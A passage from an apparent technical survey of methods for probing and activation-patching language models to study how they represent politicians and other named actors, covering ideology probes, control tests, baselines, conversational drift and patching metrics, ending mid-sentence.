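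The researchers used one prompt per lawmaker. For Warren, the request was "Generate a statement by Elizabeth Warren, a politician in the United States." They started the model's reply with "In 2019, Elizabeth Warren said that" and recorded the activations at the end of this text, before the model wrote anything. The probes therefore read the model's state when it is about to speak for Warren, which may differ from its state just after it reads her name.

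They probed the outputs of individual attention heads instead of the residual stream. Llama-2-7b-chat has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so they trained 1,024 ridge regression probes, one for each head's 128-number output. Small inputs are an advantage when there are so few lawmakers to train on. Tam prefers the residual stream because it accumulates the contributions of all the heads and MLP blocks.

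To score the probes, Kim and colleagues split the lawmakers at random into two halves of 276. They trained on one half, predicted the other, swapped the halves and averaged the two rank correlations. The best single heads reached 0.854 in Llama-2-7b-chat, 0.846 in Mistral-7b-instruct and 0.861 in Vicuna-7b. Averaging the predictions of the 32 best heads raised these to 0.870, 0.864 and 0.885. Non-linear probes did about as well as the single linear ones in Mistral-7b-instruct (0.838) and Vicuna-7b (0.872), as they did in Llama-2-7b-chat.

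With so many heads to choose from, some probe might fit almost any set of labels. The researchers tested this in three ways:

- They shuffled the scores among the lawmakers. The best correlation fell to about 0.15. It was not zero, presumably because the best of 1,024 useless probes will do fairly well by luck.
- They replaced each score y with sin(10y), which rises and falls several times between the liberal and conservative ends. The best correlation was about 0.55.
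- They cubed the scores, which keeps the lawmakers in the same order but changes the distances between them. The rank correlation stayed at about 0.84, but the share of variance that the probe explained in Llama-2-7b-chat fell from 0.82 to 0.61.

These results show that the probes cannot fit just anything. They also suggest that distances in the activations match the original scores better than the cubed scores.

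Party alone may explain much of this result. Balp-Straffon and colleagues checked their own probes against a classifier trained on basic facts about each prompt, with no activations. It was right 80% of the time, which makes their probes' 97% less impressive than it sounds. A comparable baseline can be calculated for Congress. If the two parties were the same size and every Democrat were more liberal than every Republican, which is close to the truth in this Congress, a predictor that used only each lawmaker's party would have a rank correlation of about 0.87 with the true scores. That is as good as the best single heads and about as good as the averages of 32 heads.

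The models may still represent more than party. A probe might capture differences within each party while making a few mistakes between them, but the overall correlation doesn't show whether it does. Correlations calculated separately for Democrats and Republicans would be much more informative.

The probes' success with news outlets is some evidence of a more general political scale, because outlets have no voting records for the model to have memorised. Across 400 outlets, the correlation with human ratings of slant was nearly as high in Mistral-7b-instruct (0.764) and Vicuna-7b (0.720) as in Llama-2-7b-chat. The probes worked less consistently for political parties around the world. Across 411 parties, the correlation in Llama-2-7b-chat was 0.531, but it ranged from above 0.9 in New Zealand and Australia to negative in some countries.

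Kim and colleagues also used the probes' weights for steering. At each of the most predictive heads, and for every token the model generated, they replaced the activation x with

x + αsθ,

where θ is the probe's weights, s is the typical spread of activations at that head, and a positive α pushes the text in a conservative direction. They generated 1,134 short essays on issues such as abortion and immigration, with α between −30 and 30. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated their slant, after its ratings of 21 essays had closely matched the average of ten human raters. When the researchers steered at least 64 heads, the correlation between α and the rated slant was 0.607 in Llama-2-7b-chat, 0.396 in Mistral-7b-instruct and 0.381 in Vicuna-7b. Beyond ±30, most of the output was incoherent.

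In Llama-2-7b-chat, steering heads before layer 22 gave a correlation of 0.540, while steering later heads had almost no effect (−0.022). Yet one of the ten heads that best predicted ideology was in layer 26. A probe may therefore accurately predict an attribute from a layer where changing that attribute has little effect on what the model writes.

### The European Parliament

Nourji (2026), in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, repeated the procedure on the same Congress, on three earlier ones, and on 695 members of the European Parliament who served between 1999 and 2004. The European labels also came from voting records. The models were the three that Zhang had used in 2025 to test political directions on other tasks. Nourji trained new probes for each group of politicians and reported the best head's rank correlation:

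| Politicians and task | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 116th Congress, write a statement | 0.854 | 0.881 | 0.833 |
| 106th–108th Congresses, write a statement | 0.828–0.839 | 0.866–0.874 | 0.798–0.813 |
| European Parliament, write a statement | 0.415 | 0.667 | 0.458 |
| 116th Congress, spell the name backwards | 0.771 | 0.682 | 0.692 |

The European scores are much lower, and the age of the data is not the main reason, because the earlier Congresses cover the same years. Nourji suggests that members of the European Parliament appear less often in English text, that much of the text about them is in other languages, and that the European left–right scale may not match the American one. The probes also generalised less well, with a gap between training and test scores of 0.075–0.169 for the Europeans and 0.010–0.023 for the 116th Congress. This would be expected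 if the models encoded little information about many of the Europeans. Testing how much information each model encodes about each member would help to separate these explanations. The comparison probably also overstates how well the American probes work, because a probe can score highly on members of Congress just by distinguishing between the two parties.

The same heads tended to predict ideology well in both settings. Nourji ranked all the heads by how well they predicted it, and the American and European rankings had correlations of 0.85–0.92. This is fairly good evidence that the models handle American and European politics in similar ways, even though the European signal is weaker.

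The last row of the table may be the most useful for work on specific actors. Spelling a name backwards requires no knowledge of politics, yet the activations predicted the lawmakers' ideology quite well. Much of the signal therefore seems to come from the name itself, whether or not the task involves politics.

### From scores to alarms

Researchers who want to find passages about an actor in a large body of text need more than a good AUROC. Suppose an identity probe for Warren flags 95% of the passages about her and 2% of the others. On a test set with equal numbers of each, about 98% of the passages it flags would be about her.

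Now suppose that the researcher runs it on 10,000 passages, of which 100 (1%) concern Warren. The probe catches 95 of them. It also flags 2% of the other 9,900, which is 198 passages. Only 95 of its 293 alarms are right, or about 32%. In general, the share of correct alarms is

rt / (rt + (1 − r)f),

where r is the share of passages that concern the actor, t is the share of those that the probe catches, and f is the share of other passages that it wrongly flags. AUROC doesn't depend on r, so it gives no warning of this. A probe with these error rates would probably have an AUROC above 0.96. To make 90% of the alarms correct while still catching 95% of the Warren passages, the researcher would have to cut f from 2% to about 0.1%.

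The probabilities from a logistic regression probe can be misleading in the same way. Even if the probe was perfectly calibrated on training data that was half about Warren, an output of 0.9 means a 90% probability that a passage is about her only when half of all passages are. When only 1% are, the same output corresponds to a probability of about 8%.

The researcher can reduce false alarms by raising the score at which the probe flags a passage, but the probe will then miss more of the passages it should flag. Kramár and colleagues set this threshold on validation data, giving false alarms the most weight because nearly all the traffic they monitor is harmless. A researcher who plans to read every flagged passage could use a lower threshold, since checking 198 irrelevant passages takes a few hours at most.

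## Checking that the probe reads the actor and not the wording

A probe that finds nearly every passage about Elizabeth Warren in a test set may still not be detecting Warren. The test passages usually come from the same sources as the training passages, so the probe may be detecting something that tends to appear with her in both, such as the word "Elizabeth" or a discussion of bank regulation. To rule this out, researchers change one feature of the test passages at a time and score the probe again without retraining it.

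### Other names for the same actor

If the training passages all use "Elizabeth Warren", the test passages can use "Liz Warren", "Senator Warren", "Elizabth Waren" or her name in Russian. A probe that fails on all of these has probably learned the spelling. Failure on only some of them is harder to interpret, because the model itself may not connect a rare form of the name with her. If the model can state facts about Warren when asked about her by that form of the name, the probe is more likely to be at fault. Yona and colleagues used a similar test on single neurons.

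Sakata and colleagues measured how well GPT-2, two sizes of Llama-2, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B make these connections. Their data contained about 160,000 sentences mentioning 7,877 people, places, organisations and other named things. They averaged the activations of all mentions of each named thing to get a central point. They then assigned every mention to the nearest central point, which gave one cluster per named thing.

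They scored the clusters in two ways. Purity, which resembles precision, is the share of mentions in a cluster that refer to its most common member. Inverse purity, which resembles recall, is the share of a thing's mentions that end up in its own cluster. The combined score is

F1 = 2PI / (P + I),

where P is purity and I is inverse purity. Sakata and colleagues plotted F1 against the difficulty of the names and reported the area under that curve, which is not the same as AUROC. It was 0.66–0.8 for things with several names. For names that several things share, such as "Oxford" for the city and the university, it was 0.8–0.9.

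All the models did noticeably worse on things with several names when the names were spelled very differently. For the Spanish basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés, Llama-2 7B reached an F1 of only 0.5. Llama-2 7B's score for things with several names also varied by layer, rising from 0.3 before the first layer to 0.81 at layer 8, then falling in later layers. A probe might therefore fail an alias test just because it uses a late layer.

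The researchers compressed the activations to 20 dimensions because, with thousands of dimensions, even random vectors scored almost perfectly. At 20 dimensions, random vectors scored close to zero. The compression method, linear discriminant analysis, uses the correct labels to choose the dimensions, so the result is closer to that of a trained probe than the word "clustering" suggests. But FastText vectors, which are the same for a word in every context, scored much worse after the same compression, so the compression alone can't explain the models' scores.

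Confusion between names may also affect what a model says. Sakata and colleagues had Llama-2 7B complete prompts such as "[X] was founded in" for 20 organisations with similar alternative names and 20 with very different ones. On average, an organisation's most common answer made up 71% of the answers in the first group and 39% in the second. This is only a correlation, and organisations with very different alternative names may also be more obscure.

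### Namesakes and similar actors

The control set already includes Earl Warren and several similar senators, but the test set should include other Warrens and senators who were not in the probe's training data. A probe trained against Amy Klobuchar and Tammy Baldwin may reject those two but still respond to Ed Markey, the other Democratic senator for Massachusetts.

Actors that seem similar to a researcher may not have similar activations in the model. Sakata and colleagues therefore chose, as the wrong answer for each mention, the one whose activations were closest, such as Nissan for Tesla. They copied the mention's activation into a question about which of the two it referred to. Llama-2 13B chose correctly about 74% of the time when they used early layers, compared with 50% for guessing. The same approach would work for Warren, with a test set that includes the people whose average activations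 are nearest to hers. As Sakata and colleagues point out, a test can't reveal that a model confuses Barack Obama with Michelle Obama if one of them is missing from the data.

### New topics

Many passages about Warren concern banks, consumer debt or taxes on wealth. To find out whether the probe is detecting these topics, a researcher can leave whole topics, such as foreign policy, out of the training data and then test on passages about Warren and those topics. The test set also needs passages about banking that involve other people.

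Probes can perform much worse on texts unlike their training data. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) describes probes that predict how well the writer of a text knows a language. Their average agreement score was 0.587 on texts like the training data and 0.379 on texts from elsewhere, and their lead over a simple baseline shrank from 0.141 to 0.043. The probes had probably picked up on the language and topic of the texts.

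Topic is a particular problem for probes that predict ideology. "Left" and "right" mean different things on different issues, so a politician's score on a single left–right probe could depend on which issue the passage discusses. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, give the example of France's National Front, which is usually described as far right but supported left-leaning economic policies. In Llama-3 8B, they found that activations for right-leaning statements about markets overlapped with those for left-leaning statements about civil liberties. They trained separate probes for economic, diplomatic, civil and social issues, and report that these also worked well on unfamiliar statements.

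### Random labels

A probe can also succeed by memorising its training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. For comparison, they created a control task in which each word gets one of the 45 part-of-speech labels at random and keeps it wherever it occurs. "Dog" might always be an adverb. There is no pattern to find, so the probe has to memorise the label of each word. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

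selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network was just as accurate, but its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo, because a probe that can memorise random labels could have memorised the real ones. Limiting the network's hidden layer to 10 numbers raised its selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy.

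Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that each word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps probes memorise.

To adapt the control task to a probe that predicts politicians' parties, a researcher would give each politician a random party and use it for all of that person's passages. This is useful when the same people appear in the training and test data, as they would in a random split of Tam's tweets. The control adds little when everyone in the test data is new, because memorised labels don't help the probe there. Kim and colleagues shuffled ideology scores for a different purpose, to check for lucky results among 1,024 probes.

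The same control would be misleading for an identity probe, which is supposed to distinguish people. If activations represented each person clearly, random labels for people would be easy to learn. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a similar problem with a method that uses prompts instead of a separate classifier. The method scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. Selectivity, the gap between the two scores, would have ranked it as the worst method tested, while another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also objects that the best solution to a control task is pure memorisation, which makes the task quite unlike natural language.

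Shuffling the labels within each topic would be better. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* uses an equivalent control for probes that predict whether copying an activation into another run will succeed. Success depends partly on where in the text the activation comes from, so the control shuffles labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

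For Warren, the researcher would shuffle the "Warren" and "not Warren" labels within each topic, such as banking or immigration. The control probe can still learn that passages on banking are more often about her. If the real probe has an AUROC of 0.95 and the control probe 0.80, the selectivity is 0.15, and topic alone could account for two-thirds of the real probe's improvement over guessing.

### Baselines that use only the words

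A keyword search will find any passage that contains "Elizabeth Warren", so finding those passages is little evidence that a probe reads more than the wording. Passages with misleading wording are a better test. *Structured but Silent* (2026) compares probes with text classifiers at predicting which capabilities a request calls for. On ordinary requests, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B got the full label right 94% of the time, compared with 83% for a classifier that only counted words. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probe's accuracy fell to 60% and the classifier's to 39%. So the probe partly relied on wording, but less than the classifier did.

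Static word embeddings are a more demanding baseline. They give each word a fixed vector, calculated from the words that tend to appear near it in a large body of text. A name's vector is the average of its words' vectors, regardless of context. If a probe does as well on these vectors as on a model's activations, its accuracy is not evidence that the model represents anything beyond word associations.

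### Do language models have a map of the world?

A dispute over probes for places and historical figures shows how much this baseline can matter. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, collected six datasets, including one of 39,585 places around the world and one of 37,539 historical figures. They ran each name through Llama-2, recorded the activation at its last token, and trained ridge regression probes to predict latitude and longitude or year of death. They scored the probes by R², the share of the variation explained, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Llama-2-70B reached 0.911 for places and 0.835 for year of death, and Llama-2-7B reached 0.881 and 0.785. Non-linear probes were hardly any better. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that such models "possess basic ingredients of a world model".

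Gurnee and Tegmark raised an objection to their own result. If a model represents only which country a place is in, a probe can learn where each country lies and put every place at the centre of its country. The result would look like a map, but the geography would come from the probe's training labels. They tested this by leaving one country at a time out of the probe's training data. For each place, they measured error as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was, so random guessing scores 0.5. For Llama-2-70B, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164. The probe put the missing countries in roughly the right direction from the others but in the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark considered this weak evidence that the model represents location itself.

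In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz applied the same kind of probe to static embeddings of the same names, using the same train-test split. Across three sets of embeddings, the probes reached an R² of 0.50–0.59 for places and 0.42–0.57 for year of death. Barenholtz also reproduced the results for Llama-2-7B and tested a smaller model, Pythia-2.8B.

An activation in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 numbers and a static embedding has only 300, which gives the probe on Llama-2 an advantage. Barenholtz therefore compressed the activations to their first 300 principal components, the directions in which they vary most. The table gives results for the names included in GloVe, one of the sets of embeddings. The last two columns show correlations between the predicted and true order of items within the same country or century.

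| Input to the probe | R², latitude / longitude | R², year of death | Latitude within countries | Year within centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Word2Vec | 0.54 / 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Pythia-2.8B, 300 components | 0.74 / 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Llama-2-7B, 300 components | 0.86 / 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Llama-2-7B, all 4,096 numbers | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.12 |

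Compression made little difference, so the models' lead over static embeddings doesn't come from having more dimensions. But most of the lead comes from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. A predictor that guessed the average location for each place's true country reached 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Knowing each person's century gave 1.00 for year of death, rounded to two decimal places.

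Averaged word vectors also can't distinguish places or people that share a name, such as Georgia or Warren, so Barenholtz tried Wikipedia2Vec, which has one fixed vector for each Wikipedia article. On the names it covers, it scored 0.79 for both coordinates, compared with 0.89 and 0.90 for Llama-2-7B. For year of death, it scored 0.80, close to Llama-2's 0.82. The comparison favours Wikipedia2Vec because the researcher picks the right article for each name, and the places and people come from Wikipedia. Llama-2 was still much more precise about places, with a median error of 758 km against 2,448 km for Wikipedia2Vec.

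Leaving out whole continents was a harder test than leaving out single countries, and the probe did worse than guessing the average location with every type of input. When Barenholtz left out whole periods of history, the probe kept a small advantage with Llama-2, with an R² of 0.19, while its R² with static embeddings fell below zero.

As originally claimed, Llama-2's activations contain a good deal of information about places and dates, more than the words of the names can supply. The evidence that Llama-2 has a model of the world is much weaker, because fixed associations can produce similar probe accuracy. One of Barenholtz's own results partly supports Gurnee and Tegmark. After he removed everything in the activations that the country label could predict, a new probe still ordered places within countries with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. When he also removed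 what static embeddings could predict, these fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2 therefore seems to represent some geography within countries that country membership and simple word associations don't explain. Barenholtz did not test models larger than Llama-2-7B. He also did not address Gurnee and Tegmark's experiments on individual neurons, in which changing one neuron changed the decade that the model predicted for a song or book.

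Party plays much the same role for politicians as country does for places. The words around a senator's name in ordinary text probably reveal the senator's party, so an article vector might predict ideology quite well without any language model. Running that baseline on members of Congress, one party at a time, would show how much the activations add.

### Long conversations

A probe that passes all these checks on short passages can still fail later in a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to distinguish true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. They measured how well it separated the two with a margin,

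margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)],

where φ is the probe's score, q is a question, a⁺ is the true answer and a⁻ is the false one. A negative margin means that the probe tends to score false answers as more factual than true ones.

A short exchange in which the user declared "opposite day" made the margin negative. The probe may have learned to detect the answer the model was expected to give, which is usually the true one. The researchers therefore added opposite-day prompts to the training data, so the probe had to rely on something that stayed the same in both settings.

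This did not solve the problem. They replayed a conversation about whether the model was conscious and another in which it talked about chakras and came to describe itself as a god. The margin became negative again on questions related to the conversation but stayed roughly the same on basic science questions. The model's accuracy also fell from 77.8% to zero on questions about chakras, but only from 99% to 95% on general facts.

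When the model had to argue both sides of a debate about its consciousness, the margin switched back and forth with the role. Science-fiction stories had much less effect, even on similar subjects. Lampinen and colleagues think the model's activations adapt to the role it is playing. The direction may instead have always represented something like "what this character would say". Either way, a researcher who reads the score as a measure of truth will be wrong in some conversations.

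The study covers few conversations and no probes for actors, so it is unclear how far its findings apply to actor probes. Ideology probes seem most at risk. Kim and colleagues trained theirs on one-line requests, and the same score may mean something different after a model has played a conservative commentator for twenty turns. An identity probe for Warren may be more stable in conversations about other subjects. The greater worry is conversations about Warren herself, where a researcher would most want to use the probe.

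The check is to place the same labelled sentences after conversations of different lengths, including some about the actor and some with role-play, and see whether the scores stay stable. It has to use the model of interest, since the shifts were weaker in the 12B version of Gemma 3 and slight in the 4B version. Steering can go wrong in the same way, since the same intervention sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

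### Information that the model does not use

Even a probe that passes every check shows only that the information is in the activations, not that the model uses it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) demonstrated this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* with small networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some networks on ordinary data and others only on past-tense sentences, where tense could not help with the task because it never varied. Yet when they probed one type of network for tense, using new sentences in both tenses, accuracy was about 83% whichever data the network had been trained on.

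Much of this information came from the ready-made word vectors that the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues used random starting vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell to about 61–64% in most of the networks, still above the 50% expected from guessing. In another experiment, they used artificial strings of letters and inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the training strings. The letter was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could still detect it with accuracy well above chance. Networks with smaller internal vectors retained less of this irrelevant information. Current language models have very large internal vectors, which leave ample room for information about an actor that the model doesn't use in a particular answer.

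A model can also fail to use information it needs. *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) describes a test in which a language model judged whether two names referred to the same person. When both names were in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, the model recognised only 8.5% of the matching pairs. A simple classifier that compared the spellings reached a balanced accuracy of 93.3%. A linear probe could read the correct answer from the model's middle layers even on pairs the model got wrong.

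## Testing by activation patching

To learn whether a model uses its representation of Elizabeth Warren, researchers have to change that representation and see what happens to the output. In activation patching, they replace an activation with one that the same model computed for a different prompt.

### The procedure

Suppose that a model completes "Elizabeth Warren is a senator from the state of" with "Massachusetts" and "Tammy Baldwin is a senator from the state of" with "Wisconsin". The prompts differ only in the name. Ideally, both names have the same number of tokens, so that every position in one prompt has a counterpart in the other. The researcher runs the model three times:

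1. In the clean run, the model reads the Warren prompt and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model reads the Baldwin prompt and the researcher records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model reads the Baldwin prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one activation with the saved one from the same place in the Warren run. This could be the residual stream at the last token of the name in layer 10, for example.

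If the model now answers "Massachusetts", the copied activation contained something that the model uses to tell the two senators apart.

The usual measure is the logit difference. A logit is the score that a model gives a possible next token before it converts the scores to probabilities. For these prompts, the difference is

LD = logit("Massachusetts") − logit("Wisconsin").

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, divide the change that the patch causes by the gap between the two unpatched runs:

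effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted).

Suppose the logit difference is 4.0 in the clean run, −2.0 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run. The effect is 4.5 / 6.0 = 0.75, so the patch recovers three-quarters of the gap. An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. The ratio is unreliable when the clean and corrupted runs give nearly the same output, because the denominator is close to zero. *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026), which uses a similar ratio, excludes cases where the denominator is 0.05 or less.

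The researcher repeats the patched run for each layer and position. The effect will probably be large at the name in the early and middle layers and at the final token in the late layers, as Agarwal found for countries. An effect at the final token is weaker evidence of a representation of Warren, since an activation there may contain only the answer "Massachusetts". The researcher can check this by copying the same activation into prompts that ask something else about Baldwin, such as where she went to law school. If the activation carries Warren's identity, it should change that answer too.

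Copying the activations at every token of the name in the first layer has the opposite problem, because it amounts to changing the prompt and so guarantees a large effect. In *Before the Word*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) studied whether three small models represent an object's name after reading a description of it. The evidence was clearest when he copied the activations at all the description's tokens, which is close to copying the description itself, and weak when he copied them at a single token position halfway through the model's layers.

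Patching finds only what differs between the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts can locate components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not components that register a political leader or prepare the model to name a country. Similarly, patching between Warren and Baldwin can't find components that respond equally to all Democratic women in the Senate. With Ted Cruz instead of Baldwin, an effect could come from party or gender. Repeating the experiment with several of the matched controls therefore helps.

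Heimersheim and Nanda suggest patching the whole residual stream first, then attention heads and MLP blocks. Researchers can also patch single neurons, as Yona and colleagues did. In back-patching, they copy an activation from a later layer into an earlier one. In path patching, they let only one later component receive the patched activation, which shows whether one component directly affects another.

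### Sufficiency and necessity

Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the Warren answer. Copying a Baldwin activation into the Warren run tests whether the activation it replaces is necessary for the model to output "Massachusetts". Researchers call the first method denoising and the second noising, although neither has to involve noise.

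The two tests can give different results. Suppose two attention heads each carry Warren's state to the final token, and either is enough for the model to answer correctly. Restoring one brings back "Massachusetts", but corrupting one does nothing because the other still works. If both heads are needed, corrupting one breaks the answer and restoring one does nothing. Even when restoring a late-layer activation is enough to bring back the answer, earlier layers can still matter, because that activation already reflects whatever they did with Warren's name.

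Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, work out how the two measurements relate:

effect of corrupting = effect of restoring + interaction.

The interaction measures how much the activation's effect depends on the rest of the model. To calculate it, the researcher needs one more run, in which the model reads the Warren prompt with the Baldwin activation copied in:

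interaction = LD clean − LD restored − LD broken + LD corrupted,

where "restored" is the patched run described above and "broken" is the new run. Suppose that the new run lowers the logit difference only from 4.0 to 3.0. The effect of restoring is 4.5 and the effect of corrupting is 1.0, so the interaction is −3.5. A researcher who only corrupted the activation would conclude that it hardly matters.

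A result like this may occur because a backup component takes over when another component stops working. The best-known examples come from a task in which GPT-2 small reads about two people, Mary and John, one of whom hands the other a drink. If the text names John again as the giver, the model has to supply "Mary" as the recipient. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) identified "name mover" heads that copy the right name to the output, and backup heads that do so when the name movers are disabled. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which backups made up for about 70% of what a disabled component had contributed. Disabling the component still had a visible effect, but the component looked much less important than it was.

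Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured all 144 heads in GPT-2 small on this task. Restoring the strongest name mover raised the logit difference by 2.575, while corrupting it lowered the difference by only 0.294. That head ranked first by the effect of restoring but twelfth by the effect of corrupting, and four backup heads that behave like name movers fell from places 4–12 to places 15–128. Ranking by the effect of restoring, however, missed eight of nine heads that detect the repeated name or pass that information on, because restoring one of them does little unless the others are working too.

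The most direct way to find a backup is to disable the main component and measure the suspected backup again. When the researchers disabled the name movers, the effect of one backup head rose from 0.05 to 0.31. But the effects of three of the four heads that had fallen in the ranking barely changed, so a negative interaction is a reason to look for a backup but doesn't prove that one exists.

The choice of prompts also affects how far the two tests disagree. In GPT-2 small, the two tests' rankings had a correlation of 0.919 when the corrupted prompt just swapped the names, but only 0.509 when it replaced them all with unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with unrelated names was 0.15. For two prompts that differ only in the actor, the correlation should be near the high end of this range, although none of the tasks involved facts about real people.

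### Changing two components at once

Results from patching one component at a time may not predict what happens when two components change together. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, prove this for simplified networks and propose a test that can detect the problem. It compares four runs:

T = Y(A and B changed) − Y(only A changed) − Y(only B changed) + Y(neither changed),

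where Y is the logit difference. In the run where only A changes, the researcher has to hold B at its original output, since B would otherwise respond to the change in A. If T is zero, the effect of B is the same whether or not A has changed.

Kadu and colleagues applied the test to the name movers and the earlier heads that direct them. In the median run, T was about 2.6% of the name mover's typical effect, but the largest value within a run was usually much higher, with a median of 17.4%. These interactions look much smaller than the ones Vaidvanathan and colleagues found, but the two results are compatible. Kadu and colleagues fixed the name mover's output, which excludes any influence of the earlier heads on that output, while Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured how each head interacts with the entire rest of the model.

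A study of actors would need this test to support a claim such as "Warren's identity has the same effect whichever party the model represents elsewhere in the prompt". Kadu and colleagues also recommend saving both activations and outputs, fixing the success criteria in advance, and running everything twice with different batch sizes to measure rounding error. In their own study, they could not tell whether the name movers' interactions were larger than those of control heads, because most of the control values were too close to the rounding error.

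### Causal tracing and what later work changed

Meng, Bau and colleagues made patching well known in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), where they called it causal tracing. They added random noise to the tokens of a subject, such as "The Eiffel Tower", until the model no longer gave the correct answer. They then restored the original activations of several neighbouring layers at a time. Restoring MLP blocks in the early and middle layers at the subject's last token had the strongest effect, and they proposed that models recall facts there. A year later, Geva and colleagues extended this account, proposing that attention heads in later layers extract the answer.

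Zhang and Nanda repeated the MLP experiment on GPT-2 XL and found that the result depended heavily on the method:

- Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16. When they swapped the subject for a similar one, the peak was much less distinct, and it was two to five times lower.
- Restoring several layers together had a larger effect than the sum of restoring each one separately. The peak was 1.4 to 1.75 times as high, and the peak for single layers was fairly weak.
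- Measured by probability, with swapped subjects, the last token of the subject had 4.33 times the total effect of the middle tokens. Measured by logit difference, it had only 1.22 times the effect.

The evidence for a narrow band of MLP layers at the last token is therefore weaker than it first seemed. Geva and colleagues also intervened on several layers at once, so their results describe groups of layers. The broader sequence, from the name to the final token, is better supported, because Agarwal's country swaps showed much the same pattern without using noise.

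Noise can give misleading results because the model has never processed anything like it. On the Mary and John task, the name movers normally give 58% of their attention to the right name. After a swap, they give a similar share to the other name. After noise, they split their attention between the two names, 26% to 21%. When Zhang and Nanda restored the heads that direct the name movers, the logit difference recovered fully after a swap (1.04 on the normalised scale) but only by half after noise (0.49). Noise also made a head that helps with the task appear harmful.

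In a study of actors, a researcher can check for the same signs by comparing the corrupted run with an ordinary run about somebody else. If the two don't resemble each other, the corruption is probably doing more than removing the actor. Replacing the name with another actor's avoids this problem, so noise is only worth considering when no suitable control name has the same number of tokens.

### Metrics and broken models

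The same patch can look more or less effective depending on the metric. The probabilities in this table are calculated as if "Massachusetts" and "Wisconsin" were the only possible answers.

| Metric | Clean | Corrupted | Patched | Normalised effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 4.0 | −2.0 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| Probability of "Massachusetts" | 98% | 12% | 92% | 0.93 |

Probability changes quickly when the two answers are about equally likely and slowly when one is nearly certain. It can therefore overstate the effect of the component that happens to change which answer is more likely, and understate the effects of the others. Accuracy has the same problem more severely, since it changes only when the top answer does.

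Measuring effects by probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the probability of the original name in the corrupted run was only 0.03, so a harmful component could lower it by 0.03 at most, and they missed one of two known harmful heads. They found both heads using the logit difference, which has no such floor.

The logit difference can also mislead, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out. If a patch damages the model so badly that it gives both states equal logits, the logit difference rises from −2.0 to 0. This gives an effect of 2.0 / 6.0 = 0.33, although the patch contributed no information about Warren. Checking the probability of each answer separately would show that "Wisconsin" has become less likely while "Massachusetts" has not become more likely, and it takes almost no extra computing.

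Copying in activations that should not work is also a useful check. Cárdenas Piepereit used activations from other objects' descriptions, including one for a closely related object, and random vectors scaled to the same length. For Warren, a natural choice is an activation from a prompt about Deb Fischer, who represents Nebraska. If that also raises "Massachusetts" over "Wisconsin", the patch is mostly removing information about Baldwin.

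Large interventions are more likely to disrupt the model. Kim and colleagues found that steering at high strengths can make the text incoherent, but activations can also leave their normal range without any obvious sign. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested three common methods, including patching along a difference of means and patching with sparse autoencoders. All three produced activations outside the natural distribution, even though the model's behaviour looked accurate. Researchers should therefore compare the changed activations with ordinary ones as well as read the output.

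### Removing information

Another way to test necessity is to delete a property from the activations without copying in a replacement. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed this in *Amnesic Probing* to address Ravichander and colleagues' finding that probes can detect properties a model doesn't need. In one experiment, they removed information about parts of speech from the activations of BERT, an older language model, and measured how its word predictions changed. Across their experiments, high probe accuracy did not mean that the model used the property.

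For a single direction v of length 1, the removal is

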